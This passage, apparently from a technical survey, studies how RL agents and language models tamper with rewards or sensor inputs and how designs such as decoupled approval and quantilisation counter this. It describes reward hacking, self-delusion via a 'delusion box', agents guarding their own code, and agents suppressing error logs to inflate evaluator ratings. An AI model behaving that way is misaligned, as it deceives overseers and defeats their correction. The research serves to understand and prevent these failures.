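To plan with the current reward function, an agent has to be able to find out what reward an imagined state would get. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call this query access in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, and ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't allow it. They tested the idea in an earlier version of the grid, where the agent could push around the words that defined the reward. The user wanted diamonds, but there were more rocks, so a standard agent learned to change the reward word and collect rocks.

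The alternative agent learned to estimate separately how many rocks and how many diamonds it could get into the goal area. At each moment it maximised whichever estimate the current reward description specified. It earned less observed reward than the standard agent, but did much better at collecting diamonds. This worked because the designers knew in advance that only rocks and diamonds could matter. It is harder to know which estimates an agent should learn when nobody can list the relevant features.

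Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, do without query access by having the agent learn a model of its reward. The agent starts with a set of experiences that contain no reward hacking. Whenever it later receives a reward that differs noticeably from the model's prediction, it takes these steps:

1. It makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
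2. It estimates how well each copy would perform, using its current reward model and its current estimate of long-term value.
3. It learns from the new experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other.

In the paper's version of rocks and diamonds, each diamond in the goal area gives a reward of +1 per step and each rock gives −1, until the agent presses a switch that changes the observed reward for rocks to +10. An ordinary learner exploits the switch. The filtered learner rejects the experiences that would teach it to do so, because its current estimates still favour diamonds. Across four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each, the filtered learner's final performance was comparable to that of an agent trained on the true reward.

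The paper also bounds the damage an accepted experience can do. Suppose the agent's estimate of any policy's true return is off by at most ε. If the copy trained on the new experience scores at least as well as the other copy, its true return can be at most 2ε lower, because one estimate may be ε too high and the other ε too low. But nothing guarantees that ε is small, and the first set of experiences has to be clean. The researchers collected this set in a version of the gridworlds where hacking was impossible, while random movements were enough for the robots because they rarely triggered the hack. The main experiments also used the environment's true dynamics to score the copies. Every check requires training two copies and simulating their behaviour.

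If the first lesson was wrong, the filter also blocks its correction. An agent that had learned to value rocks would give a low score to the copy that learned from the user's correction, and so reject it. The filter preserves whatever the agent already values, much as walking around the user does.

### Learning a reward function that the agent can't influence

An agent that ignores possible changes to its reward function when it plans will accept corrections, but it can't prepare for them. If it expected that it might later have to gather diamonds, for instance, it could avoid pushing them into a corner. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider agents that learn their reward function and plan for what they may learn, though such agents may try to influence what they learn.

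*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The answer "banker" gives the child a reward function that is easy to satisfy and yields 10 points, while "doctor" gives it one that yields 1. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its own reward function by choosing whom to ask, so it asks its mother. Suppose that asking her also lowers the child's reward by 1 point under both reward functions. Asking its father is then better under either function, but the child still asks its mother, because 10 − 1 is more than 1.

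A learning process is called *unriggable* if the agent's behaviour can't change the average of the reward functions it might end up with, weighted by their probability. An agent can still gain by manipulating such a process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and its reward function rewards a win by that side. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two reward functions, though not the sides. Each function remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because it will then be rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

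The stronger property is that the learning process is *uninfluenceable*, which means that the reward function depends only on facts about the environment. If h is everything the agent has done and observed, and μ is a possible environment, then

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

The agent's experience can change its beliefs about which environment it is in, but it can't change which reward function goes with that environment. For example, if the child's parents always agree, asking either one only reveals an answer that was already settled.

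### Learning the intended reward directly

One way to get this property is to make the agent maximise the intended reward, R(Sₜ; Θ\*), and treat everything the user does as evidence about Θ\*. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, from the previous section, is an example. The agent can't tamper with Θ\* because it is a fact about what the designers want rather than data stored on a computer.

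The agent can still affect the user's data. If assumptions like the three above hold for the data, every path from the data to a reward passes through the agent's later actions. By the rule about information, the agent can then only want the data to be more informative about the intended reward. In the grid, if the agent knows that the user is trustworthy, it goes straight to the user, learns that the user wants diamonds, and gathers them.

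The weak point is the likelihood, the agent's model of how the data depend on the intended reward. A correction from the user should make the agent more confident that the designers want diamonds, but switching the reward parameters itself should not affect its confidence. If the likelihood treats every setting as the user's choice, the agent will become just as confident after its own tampering as after a real correction.

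The agent can't learn the right likelihood from experience because it never observes the intended reward, so the designers have to supply the likelihood. A common choice assumes that people act roughly rationally to get what they want, but this doesn't describe data that the agent has corrupted. As with the agents in the previous section that used reward as evidence, the design's safety depends on what the designers build in. The agent might also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative, or question the user more forcefully than anyone would like. Running the agent takes a lot of computation, because it has to work out what it would have learned along the way in each future it imagines.

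### The reward function that would have resulted

The other way is to use the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with a sealed envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in the envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If it is told instead to maximise the reward that someone *would have written* if nobody had switched the agent on, writing in the envelope achieves nothing.

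For each possible environment μ, the safe policy leads to various histories with known probabilities, and the original learning process assigns a reward function to each history. Averaging over these histories gives P(R | μ), which doesn't depend on what the agent actually does. The agent then uses this reward function to score the actual history. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has already learned how the user makes corrections can work out that this policy would lead to a reward for diamonds, and start gathering them without visiting the user.

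Armstrong and colleagues compared this design with a standard learner on a small grid that contained both parents, some money and a stethoscope. The safe policy was to ask the mother, so they counted the mother's answer as correct. Each move cost 0.1. They trained each agent 1,000 times with Q-learning and found three kinds of bad behaviour in the standard learner:

| What the parents say | Standard learner | Its true reward | Counterfactual learner's true reward |
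|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother to hear an answer it could predict, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second case, the learner knows what answer it would get, but its reward function remains an even mixture of the two careers until it asks. Under that mixture, the money looks worth 4.9 after subtracting the penalty for the move, so the learner does better by its own measure if it doesn't ask.

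This design avoids having to specify what tampered data look like, as long as the agent can learn how people produce the reward function and people would produce it the same way in the real and the imagined world. Its weak point is the safe policy. If that policy never leads to a situation where the user notices a problem, the agent may ignore a correction the user makes in the real world. In the parent example, choosing the mother as the default also determined whose answer was right. The method takes a lot of computation, since the agent has to predict both what will happen and what would have happened under the safe policy.

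Armstrong and colleagues identify a difficulty with both methods. If people can change a learning process while the agent is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle many details beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise, in which the agent plans for what it will learn but ignores changes to the learning process itself. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent has no reason to resist. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and Krakovna, 2020) instead removes the gain from tampering through the choice of feedback.

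### Influence without an incentive

All of these designs remove a reason for an agent to alter the reward function, but an agent can also influence it unintentionally. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how this could happen when developers train language models on human judgements. If a language model's better answers also tend to promote a brand, people who prefer those answers will teach the reward model to favour that brand. Training then strengthens the language model's bias, even though it is not aiming for higher reward and need not know that it is being trained.

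The opposite gap is possible too, where the best policy does the task but the trained agent doesn't. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, November 2026) tested a reward modelled on needs such as hunger. In a simulated room called DoorKey, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Besides the reward for reaching the goal, it received one for satisfying three needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need h was a number between 0 and 1 that started at 0.5 and grew over time. The discomfort D was the sum of the squares of the three needs, and the extra reward at each step was the fall in discomfort, D(hₜ) − D(hₜ₊₁).

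Over an episode, these rewards add up to the discomfort at the start minus the discomfort at the end, because the intermediate terms cancel. The agent therefore can't collect more than 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, however it behaves. Such a small, fixed limit might seem to make the reward safe from exploitation.

Metoyer then gave some agents an action that set all three needs to zero. These agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, while agents without the action solved it in 71 of 80. In a second environment, KeyCorridor, agents with the action succeeded in 0 of 20 runs and agents without it succeeded in all 20.

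The agents could have earned more reward by completing the task than by giving up on it. An episode in which the agent failed could earn at most 0.75. In each of 200 sampled room layouts, an agent that reset its needs once or twice and also reached the goal could earn at least 1.46, with later rewards discounted. The trained agents earned about 0.7. They had not become skilled at pressing the button either. Their choices remained close to random, and when needs grew at the slower rate, they pressed it less often than chance. Metoyer suggests that almost random behaviour already kept the needs low and collected most of the available 0.75, which drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal, but did not test this explanation. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored the task in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 restored it in only 3.

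The action changes the needs that the reward function takes as input, but not the formula for the reward. This report, like Metoyer, classifies that as input tampering, so the result isn't direct evidence that agents will alter their reward functions. Planning with the current reward function wouldn't have removed the gain from pressing the button, because that function also gives a reward when the needs drop to zero. The experiment does bear on how far the diagrams can be relied on to predict what trained agents do. The diagrams describe the incentives under the best policy, and these agents, trained with one common algorithm on two simple tasks, ended up far from that policy. An agent with no incentive to alter its reward function could fail in a similar way if altering it were easy and gave a quick reward during training, but the experiment did not test this.

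## Altering what the reward function sees

An agent that evaluates plans with its current reward function has no reason to rewrite that function, but it may still gain by feeding the function false inputs, for example by taping a photograph of a diamond over the camera.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), model this problem with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's inputs. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program d for the box. When the world produces an observation o, the agent receives d(o) instead. The box passes observations through unchanged until the agent reprograms it. It represents any way an agent might control its own inputs.

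They consider four idealised agents based on AIXI, which differ only in what they maximise, and argue informally that three of them would use the box.

A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to show the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the existence of a box, and r̄ its average reward if there is a box but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1, which generously assumes full reward in any world without a box. The agent will therefore start using the box no later than when

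P > 1/(2 − r̄).

If r̄ is 0.6, the threshold is about 71%. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to be as confident as it needs to be.

A goal-seeking agent scores 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that score's value. Suppose reaching the goal would take 10 steps, but the box could display a convincing sequence of observations in 3. Faking success is worth at least P · 2⁻³ and real success is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent will use the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%.

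A prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It uses the box to replace the complicated outside world with a sequence that is easy to predict.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone. It tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, and it learns little from observations it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows the true environment, and they expect a learning version to behave similarly. This is hardly a general remedy, since designers usually want an agent to do something other than learn.

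Using the box carries no risk for these agents, because nothing in the world can harm them. Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case where the only possible replacement is a program that always gets zero reward, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. Cohen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about an agent that guards its camera.

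### A grid with a taped-over camera

Everitt and colleagues turn the idea into a formal model by giving the observation a parameter that the agent can change:

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ).

Here Θᴼₜ describes how the observation depends on the task-relevant features of the state. The reward function takes only observations and actions as input. Input tampering means pushing Θᴼₜ outside its intended range.

The definition refers to task-relevant features because holding a picture in front of a lens changes how the camera's image depends on where the diamonds are, but not how the camera works. In a causal influence diagram, the incentive to tamper appears as the path A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂.

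In their version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent sees only the four tiles to its upper right. The reward is the number of diamonds in its latest observation of the goal area. Two special tiles alter what it sees. Each visit to one adds a picture of a diamond to one of the four visible tiles, and each visit to the other adds a picture of a rock. The pictures move with the agent. If it tries to add a fifth, they all disappear.

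The policy with the highest observed reward visits the diamond-picture tile until all four visible tiles show a diamond, and then looks at the goal area. If the four tiles it sees are all in the goal area, it receives a reward of 4 per step. The grid contains only one real diamond, so an agent that did the task could receive at most 1. The tampering agent's intended reward is 0, because it never moves the diamond.

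Input tampering is harder to prevent than reward-function tampering in one respect. The remedy for reward-function tampering is to have the agent score imagined futures with its current reward function, which is possible because designers can run a reward function on any input. A camera can't record an imagined future, so to apply the same remedy to input tampering, the agent would need some way to work out what an untampered camera would show in each future it considers.

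### Sharing a sensor

Tampering has a drawback for the agent if it shares a camera with the reward function. An agent with four fake diamonds in its view can't see walls, rocks or the real diamond, and may need that information to earn more reward. The path in the diagram from Oₜ through the next action Aₜ to the reward Rₜ₊₁ represents this need. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that camera and still see where it is going.

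Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent only has to replace the number that represents its reward, so it still receives all other information from the world. Their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they lose that information.

Sharing a sensor is a weak safeguard, though, because the agent may eventually stop needing to see. In the grid, it only has to remember the way to the goal area. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent in a dangerous world might first find a place where it is safe to be blind, and then switch on the box.

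### Rewards that depend on the whole history

A reward function that takes only the latest image as input can't detect that the agent has just visited the tile that adds fake diamonds. A history-based reward function takes all past observations and actions as input. Everitt and colleagues show that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is always a history-based reward function that avoids input tampering.

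A deterministic policy π always chooses the same action after the same history, so the reward function can check every action against it:

Rₜ = 1 if Aₖ = π(O₁, A₁, …, Oₖ) for every k < t, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that departs from π even once gets no reward from then on. In the grid, the reward function could give reward only if the agent moves one step up, then one step right, and then stops, which is the best way to gather the diamond.

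This helps little in practice because designers who already have π could run it. They usually want a reward function that recognises when the task is done and an agent that finds a good way to do it. They could instead stop all reward once the agent visits a tile known to add fake diamonds, but this would prevent only the kinds of tampering they had thought of.

A suitable policy may not even exist. If the environment is random or unfamiliar, no policy can reliably do the task unless the observations carry some information about it. A history-based reward function also can't prevent reward-function tampering, because it can't withhold reward once the agent has replaced it.

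### Rewards based on the agent's beliefs

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes that an agent compute its reward from its model of the world instead of directly from its observations. Hibbard gives the example of an owner who cares about the happiness of dogs that are out of sight. The owner believes they are resting in the kitchen, and judges from this that they are reasonably happy. Watching a film changes what the owner sees and hears, but not what the owner believes about the dogs.

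The agent first learns a model q from its history h of actions and observations. The model assigns a probability to each possible sequence z of hidden states, and the agent averages over them:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z).

The history includes the agent's actions, so the model can account for the agent having altered its own observations. If the agent tapes the apricot photograph over the lens, its belief about the plate doesn't change, so under Hibbard's proposal it expects no extra reward.

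In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, the agent can directly observe a variable that is either true or false. The variable takes a new random value every fourth step and keeps it in between. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value. If it watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so its average score is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875.

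The agent can also make its observation show any value it chooses. If it always does this, it can no longer keep track of the real variable, and its average score falls to 0.5. If the score depended on the displayed value instead, the agent could display whatever it had predicted and score 1 every time.

Here the agent protects its observations because it needs new information. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would have no further use for observations. Such an agent would also gain nothing from fooling itself. Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove that agents of this kind never delude themselves.

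*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that basing utility on the state does not guarantee that an agent will avoid wireheading. Some utility functions may directly favour self-delusion. An agent that is still learning which utility function is correct might also alter the evidence to favour one that is easier to satisfy, like the child who asks the parent who will say "banker".

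### Where belief-based rewards can fail

Designers have to write the reward function before the agent has learned its model, so Hibbard suggests giving the agent descriptions to match against the model later. For instance, if the reward is 1 whenever John Smith is healthy, the agent needs to find the parts of its model that correspond to John Smith and to his health. The descriptions could include his address and photographs of him, but they may match nothing in the model, or several things.

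The proposal also requires the agent's model to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short note in favour of the proposal, replies that an agent with a bad model will have much simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair.

Everitt and colleagues study a version in which the reward function takes the agent's belief state as its input. This can work in the taped-camera grid, where the agent starts with a clear view and can clear it again by trying to add a fifth picture. To predict what it would see then, the agent's model must track the real diamond. A reward function that uses this part of the belief state will give no reward for the pictures.

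One difficulty is that further training may change how the model represents the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that the diamond is in the goal area, and its model represents this as (0.9, 0.1). After more training, the model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function based on the first number would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed.

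An agent that foresees such changes may try to prevent further training of its model, or to adjust its reward function to fit the updated model. An agent that plans as though its model will never change has no reason to interfere, as long as the reward function is fixed and the model can't directly affect the world. But its developers still have to make sure that the reward function can read each new version of the model.

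The reward function may also misinterpret a belief state even if the model stays the same. The agent could then earn reward by reaching a belief state that the reward function wrongly scores as success. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the agent doesn't tamper with its model, its beliefs have a stable relationship to the world and can in principle be interpreted. In practice, the belief state may be the internal state of a neural network, which is much harder to interpret than a pair of probabilities.

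Finally, the history may not contain the information the reward function needs. A belief state can't contain more information than the observations and actions it summarises. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent progress on the task only if some future observation might reveal that progress. If no camera will ever show what is behind a certain door, the model can predict every image perfectly without representing what is there. Designers can reduce this problem by giving a reward only when it is clear that the agent has done the task. This encourages the agent to produce evidence, but it doesn't help if no evidence is possible.

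### Evaluators who see only part of the state

People who judge an agent's work often have a limited view too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators compare examples of an agent's behaviour, and developers train a reward model to predict which ones the evaluators prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the agent sees the full state but the evaluator sees only part of it, such as a log file.

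Let s be a sequence of states, G(s) its true return and O(s) what the evaluator sees. The evaluator can't be sure what happened, so they have a belief B(s′ | O(s)) about each sequence s′ that might have produced those observations. To them, the sequence appears to be worth

G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′).

Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator usually prefers whichever example appears to be worth more, and does so more reliably when the difference is larger. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. If each state always produces the same observation, with unlimited data RLHF learns G_obs, up to a constant, instead of G. The agent then optimises how good its behaviour looks.

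The evaluator can overestimate or underestimate a sequence:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

For a policy π, let J(π) be its average true return and J_obs(π) its average apparent return. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, such as the one that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs than the reference policy.
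- *Overjustification* means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower J. Their example is a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that if a policy is best according to RLHF but not truly best, it must show at least one of these failures when compared with any truly best policy that RLHF would not choose. This is because J_obs − J always equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. The policy that RLHF chooses has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so its difference is larger, which requires higher average overestimation or lower average underestimation.

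### Hiding an error message

In their main example, an agent installs a graphics driver, which earns a reward of 1. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, software for running programs on a graphics card. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure subtracts a further penalty r, because the evaluator doesn't want the agent to hide errors.

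If the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator doesn't know whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. Let b be the probability that they give to a hidden failure. Such a log then appears to be worth

b · (1 − 5 − r) + (1 − b) · 1 = 1 − b(5 + r).

The table gives the average returns for r = 1 in two situations:

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True return (success 50%, b = 50%) | Apparent return | True return (success 10%, b = 90%) | Apparent return |
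|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries to install CUDA, with errors logged | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA, with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the installation has a 50% chance of success, the agent should attempt it and log any errors. But a visible failure is worth −4, while a log that mentions only the driver appears to be worth −2. RLHF therefore favours suppressing the errors, which is deceptive inflation. This happens whenever the installation is worth attempting and b is below 5/(5 + r), which is about 83% here.

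A more suspicious evaluator doesn't solve the problem. When success is unlikely and b is 90%, the agent should stop after installing the driver, but the evaluator would probably think that the agent had hidden a failure. RLHF then produces overjustification by favouring an installation attempt that will probably fail, simply because the evaluator can see what happened.

As with a reward function that has its own camera, the agent loses nothing by suppressing the messages, because the agent still sees the full state. If the evaluator knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its effects, they could work out its average return without the log, and the gap between true and apparent returns would disappear. Real evaluators are unlikely to know this much.

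Language models also learn to exploit what a grader can't see. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions by searching for information, and gave them access to a forbidden tool that revealed the correct answers. The reward depended on the visible outcome, not on how the model reached it, so the models could benefit from the tool without falsifying what the grader saw. After reinforcement learning, they used it almost every time.

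### Interpreting feedback through beliefs

If developers knew what an evaluator believed, they could interpret the feedback accordingly. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly, in two situations from the CUDA example and two from a similar installation task. Standard RLHF did not find the best policy in any of the four, while a version that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three. The researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

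The remaining failure was in the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success and b = 50%. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the feedback determines only an average of the two outcomes' values. A reward function that gives an enormous reward for succeeding with errors suppressed can fit the feedback perfectly, and an agent trained on it would suppress errors. As in the house with two rooms, more data of the same kind can't rule out this reward function.

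People also don't form beliefs about every detail of an environment. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore models beliefs about a limited set of features, such as whether a robot hand is holding a ball. Suppose an evaluator gives a score of 1 to a video in which the hand is in front of the ball but not holding it. If developers know that the evaluator believed the hand was holding the ball, they can infer that *holding the ball* is worth 1 and give this video a return of 0.

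This can recover the evaluator's values completely if their beliefs vary enough to separate the features. If they always believe that two features occur together, their feedback can't show how much they value each one. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of large AI models to approximate what evaluators believe. Their work is theoretical, and they describe this part as a preliminary proposal.

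### When a helpful assistant hides information

An agent may hide information from the person it works for even if they share the same goal. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, consider an assistant that shares a person's goals but may not know exactly what they are. They say an action interferes with the person's observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the person more information.

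Suppose a user wants to install one of ten versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which versions will work with the user's other software. If the assistant can't send a message, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. A user who knows the assistant does this learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. If the assistant can communicate freely, it doesn't need to interfere with the list, but real messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

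An assistant may also interfere to find out what the user wants. In another example, it makes two similar computers look very different and learns from the user's choice which kind they prefer. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant doesn't need to do this if it and the user can communicate freely.

Human error creates a further reason to hide information, even if the assistant knows nothing that the user doesn't. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings. One is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A short summary shows which setting is better, while the full manual also shows by how much. If the difference in expected value is x, the user chooses correctly with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so they make more mistakes when x is smaller.

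With the summary, the user thinks the better setting is worth 4 on average and chooses it 98.2% of the time, which gives an expected value of 4 × 0.982 = 3.93. With the manual, the user is right 73.1% of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7, which gives an expected value of (0.731 + 7 × 0.999)/2 = 3.86. The user therefore does slightly better when the assistant shows only the summary.

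## Feedback designs that remove the gain from tampering

Decoupled feedback is feedback about a state other than the agent's current one, or an action other than the one it has just taken. It would let the house robot check its faulty shower sensor from the kitchen. Everitt and colleagues work out when such checks are enough to recover the true rewards.

### Checking one state from another

In the decoupled version of their model, an agent in state s gets a reading R̂ₛ(s′) of the reward for a randomly chosen state s′. The reading may be blank, because the agent may not be able to learn about s′ from s.

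Everitt and colleagues again assume that designers have made some states safe and that at most q of the others are corrupt. A corrupt state can falsify any reading the agent takes there, whichever state the reading is about, but it can't affect readings taken elsewhere. This fits a broken sensor well. A short circuit in the shower spoils any reading the robot takes there, but not those it takes in the kitchen.

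If the agent can get from any state to any other, it can learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected time, provided that each state s′ meets at least one of these conditions:

- the agent can observe the reward of s′ from a safe state
- the agent can observe the reward of s′ from more than 2q states.

A reading from a safe state is always right. Without one, the agent can take a majority vote. If q is 2, at most two readings are false, so with readings from five states, at least three are correct and agree. With only four readings, two false ones could match each other and tie with the two correct ones.

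In the proof, the agent moves at random until it has collected every reading it needs. The bound on how long this takes grows exponentially with the time needed to cross the environment, so the theorem shows that the agent can learn the true reward, but not that it can do so quickly. Once the CR agent, which maximises expected true reward, has learned the true reward, its average regret falls towards zero. With ordinary feedback, its average regret could stay at 1 − 1/n per step.

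The earlier example with two states, rewards of 0 or 1 and at most one corrupt state comes out differently with decoupled feedback. Each pair below gives the reward of state 1 and then that of state 2:

| Feedback | Readings taken in state 1 | Readings taken in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, blank) | (blank, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

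If the true rewards were anything other than (0, 1), both states would have given a false reading, but the agent knows that at most one of them can. Under the theorem, the agent would need readings from three states here, but two are enough because they agree. If they had disagreed, the agent would have needed a third to decide between them.

Everitt and colleagues use these conditions to compare sources of feedback. Ordinary rewards meet them only if no state is corrupt. An agent that watches people's choices learns mainly about states it could soon reach, so it may get too few readings. Stories, including novels and news reports, can describe almost any situation, and the agent can come across them almost anywhere. A careful human evaluation can take place in a safe state, such as the lab. Everitt and colleagues expect agents that combine several sources to be the safest.

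A majority vote doesn't correct errors that depend on what the feedback is about rather than where the agent receives it. If people wrongly believe that standing in the shower is useful work, the robot will get the same wrong feedback in every room. And if designers can't limit the corruption at all, the No Free Lunch theorem still applies, because the agent can't distinguish a world where every state gives the same false readings from one where the readings are true.

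### Choosing at random among good options

Quantilisation uses only ordinary rewards. The agent visits every state, lists the states whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, picks one of them at random and stays there.

Suppose there are n states, at most q of them are corrupt, and high rewards are common in the sense used earlier. At least (1 − δ)n states will then be on the list. In the worst case, the corrupt ones are all on it and are truly worth 0, while the others are worth at least δ. The agent's average true reward per step is therefore at least

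δ · (1 − q / ((1 − δ)n)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/n), which limits the regret to

1 − (1 − √(q/n))² per step.

If one of 1,000 states is corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and the list contains at least 32 states. The agent then has at most a 3% chance of picking the corrupt state, and its regret is at most about 0.06 per step. Under similar assumptions, the agents that settled on a single favourite reading could have a regret close to 1.

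Randomness helps because an agent that looks for the highest reading tends to find the states where readings are inflated. It wouldn't help if corrupt states were scattered by chance. The kind of randomness also matters. Many learning algorithms take the action they rate highest most of the time and a random action otherwise. If one of a hundred doors leads to a room that is truly worth 0.9 and the rest lead to a room that falsely reads 1, a random door almost always leads to the false room. A quantilising agent chooses at random between the two rooms, not among the doors, so it has an even chance of picking the room worth 0.9.

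Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid also had between one and four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. With four goal tiles, ordinary Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.01. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 averaged the same observed reward and a true reward of 0.77.

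With only one goal tile, the same quantilising agent averaged a true reward of 0.05. An even choice between the two tiles above the threshold would have given about 0.45, so the simple definition doesn't fully describe how the agent behaved. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised the true reward to 0.38. But designers who could see only the observed rewards, 0.98 for the higher threshold and 0.84 for the lower one, would have chosen the wrong threshold.

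Few real tasks let an agent earn reward by staying in one state. A more general version picks among policies that get their rewards from different states, but its guarantee is much weaker when the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewards. This version also requires estimating the value of every fixed policy, which is impractical. In the boat race, circling in the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent willing to give up 20% of its score could choose from many winning policies. An agent that can rewrite its own reward might have to give up far more. Everitt and colleagues still think quantilisation could help there, because such tampering may require a rare and deliberate sequence of actions. *MONA* is less optimistic about quantilisation because designers have no good way to choose its threshold.

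### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato and colleagues applied decoupling to actions, in a form that works with neural networks. In their method, decoupled approval, a supervisor gives an action a rating, called approval, for how good it is overall, including its later consequences. The rating already covers the future, so the agent only has to look for the action with the highest approval at each step. This is myopic optimisation, which amounts to training with a discount factor of 0.

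Each step of training goes as follows:

1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws an action a and a query k independently from its current policy π. They are sometimes the same action.
3. It takes action a, and the world moves to a new state s′.
4. It receives the supervisor's approval of k, which may have been corrupted if a tampered with the feedback.
5. It updates its policy using the feedback on k. It makes no update for a.

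If θ stands for the policy's parameters, α for the size of the update and D̃ for the feedback received, the last step is

θ ← θ + α · D̃ · ∇ log π(k | s).

If a supervisor scored every proposed action before the agent carried it out, an act of tampering could not affect its own score, but the agent would have to wait for the supervisor at every step. Decoupled approval lets the agent act without waiting, and the action it asks about is chosen independently of the action that may be corrupting the feedback.

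Suppose that tampering adds some amount c(s′) to the feedback, and that this amount is the same whichever action the agent asked about. Let d(s, k) be the honest approval. Leaving out α, the average update is

E[(d(s, k) + c(s′)) · ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[d(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The last term is a product of two averages because s′ depends on a, and a is independent of k. Its second factor is

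E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σₖ π(k | s) · ∇ log π(k | s) = ∇ Σₖ π(k | s) = ∇ 1 = 0.

The probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so an equal push towards every action changes nothing. On average, the corruption therefore cancels and the agent learns what it would have learned from uncorrupted feedback. In ordinary training, k is always the same as a, so the corruption depends on k and doesn't cancel.

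Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor gives an approval of 1, or tamper, which earns an approval of 0 but adds 10 to all feedback:

| Action taken | Action asked about | Feedback |
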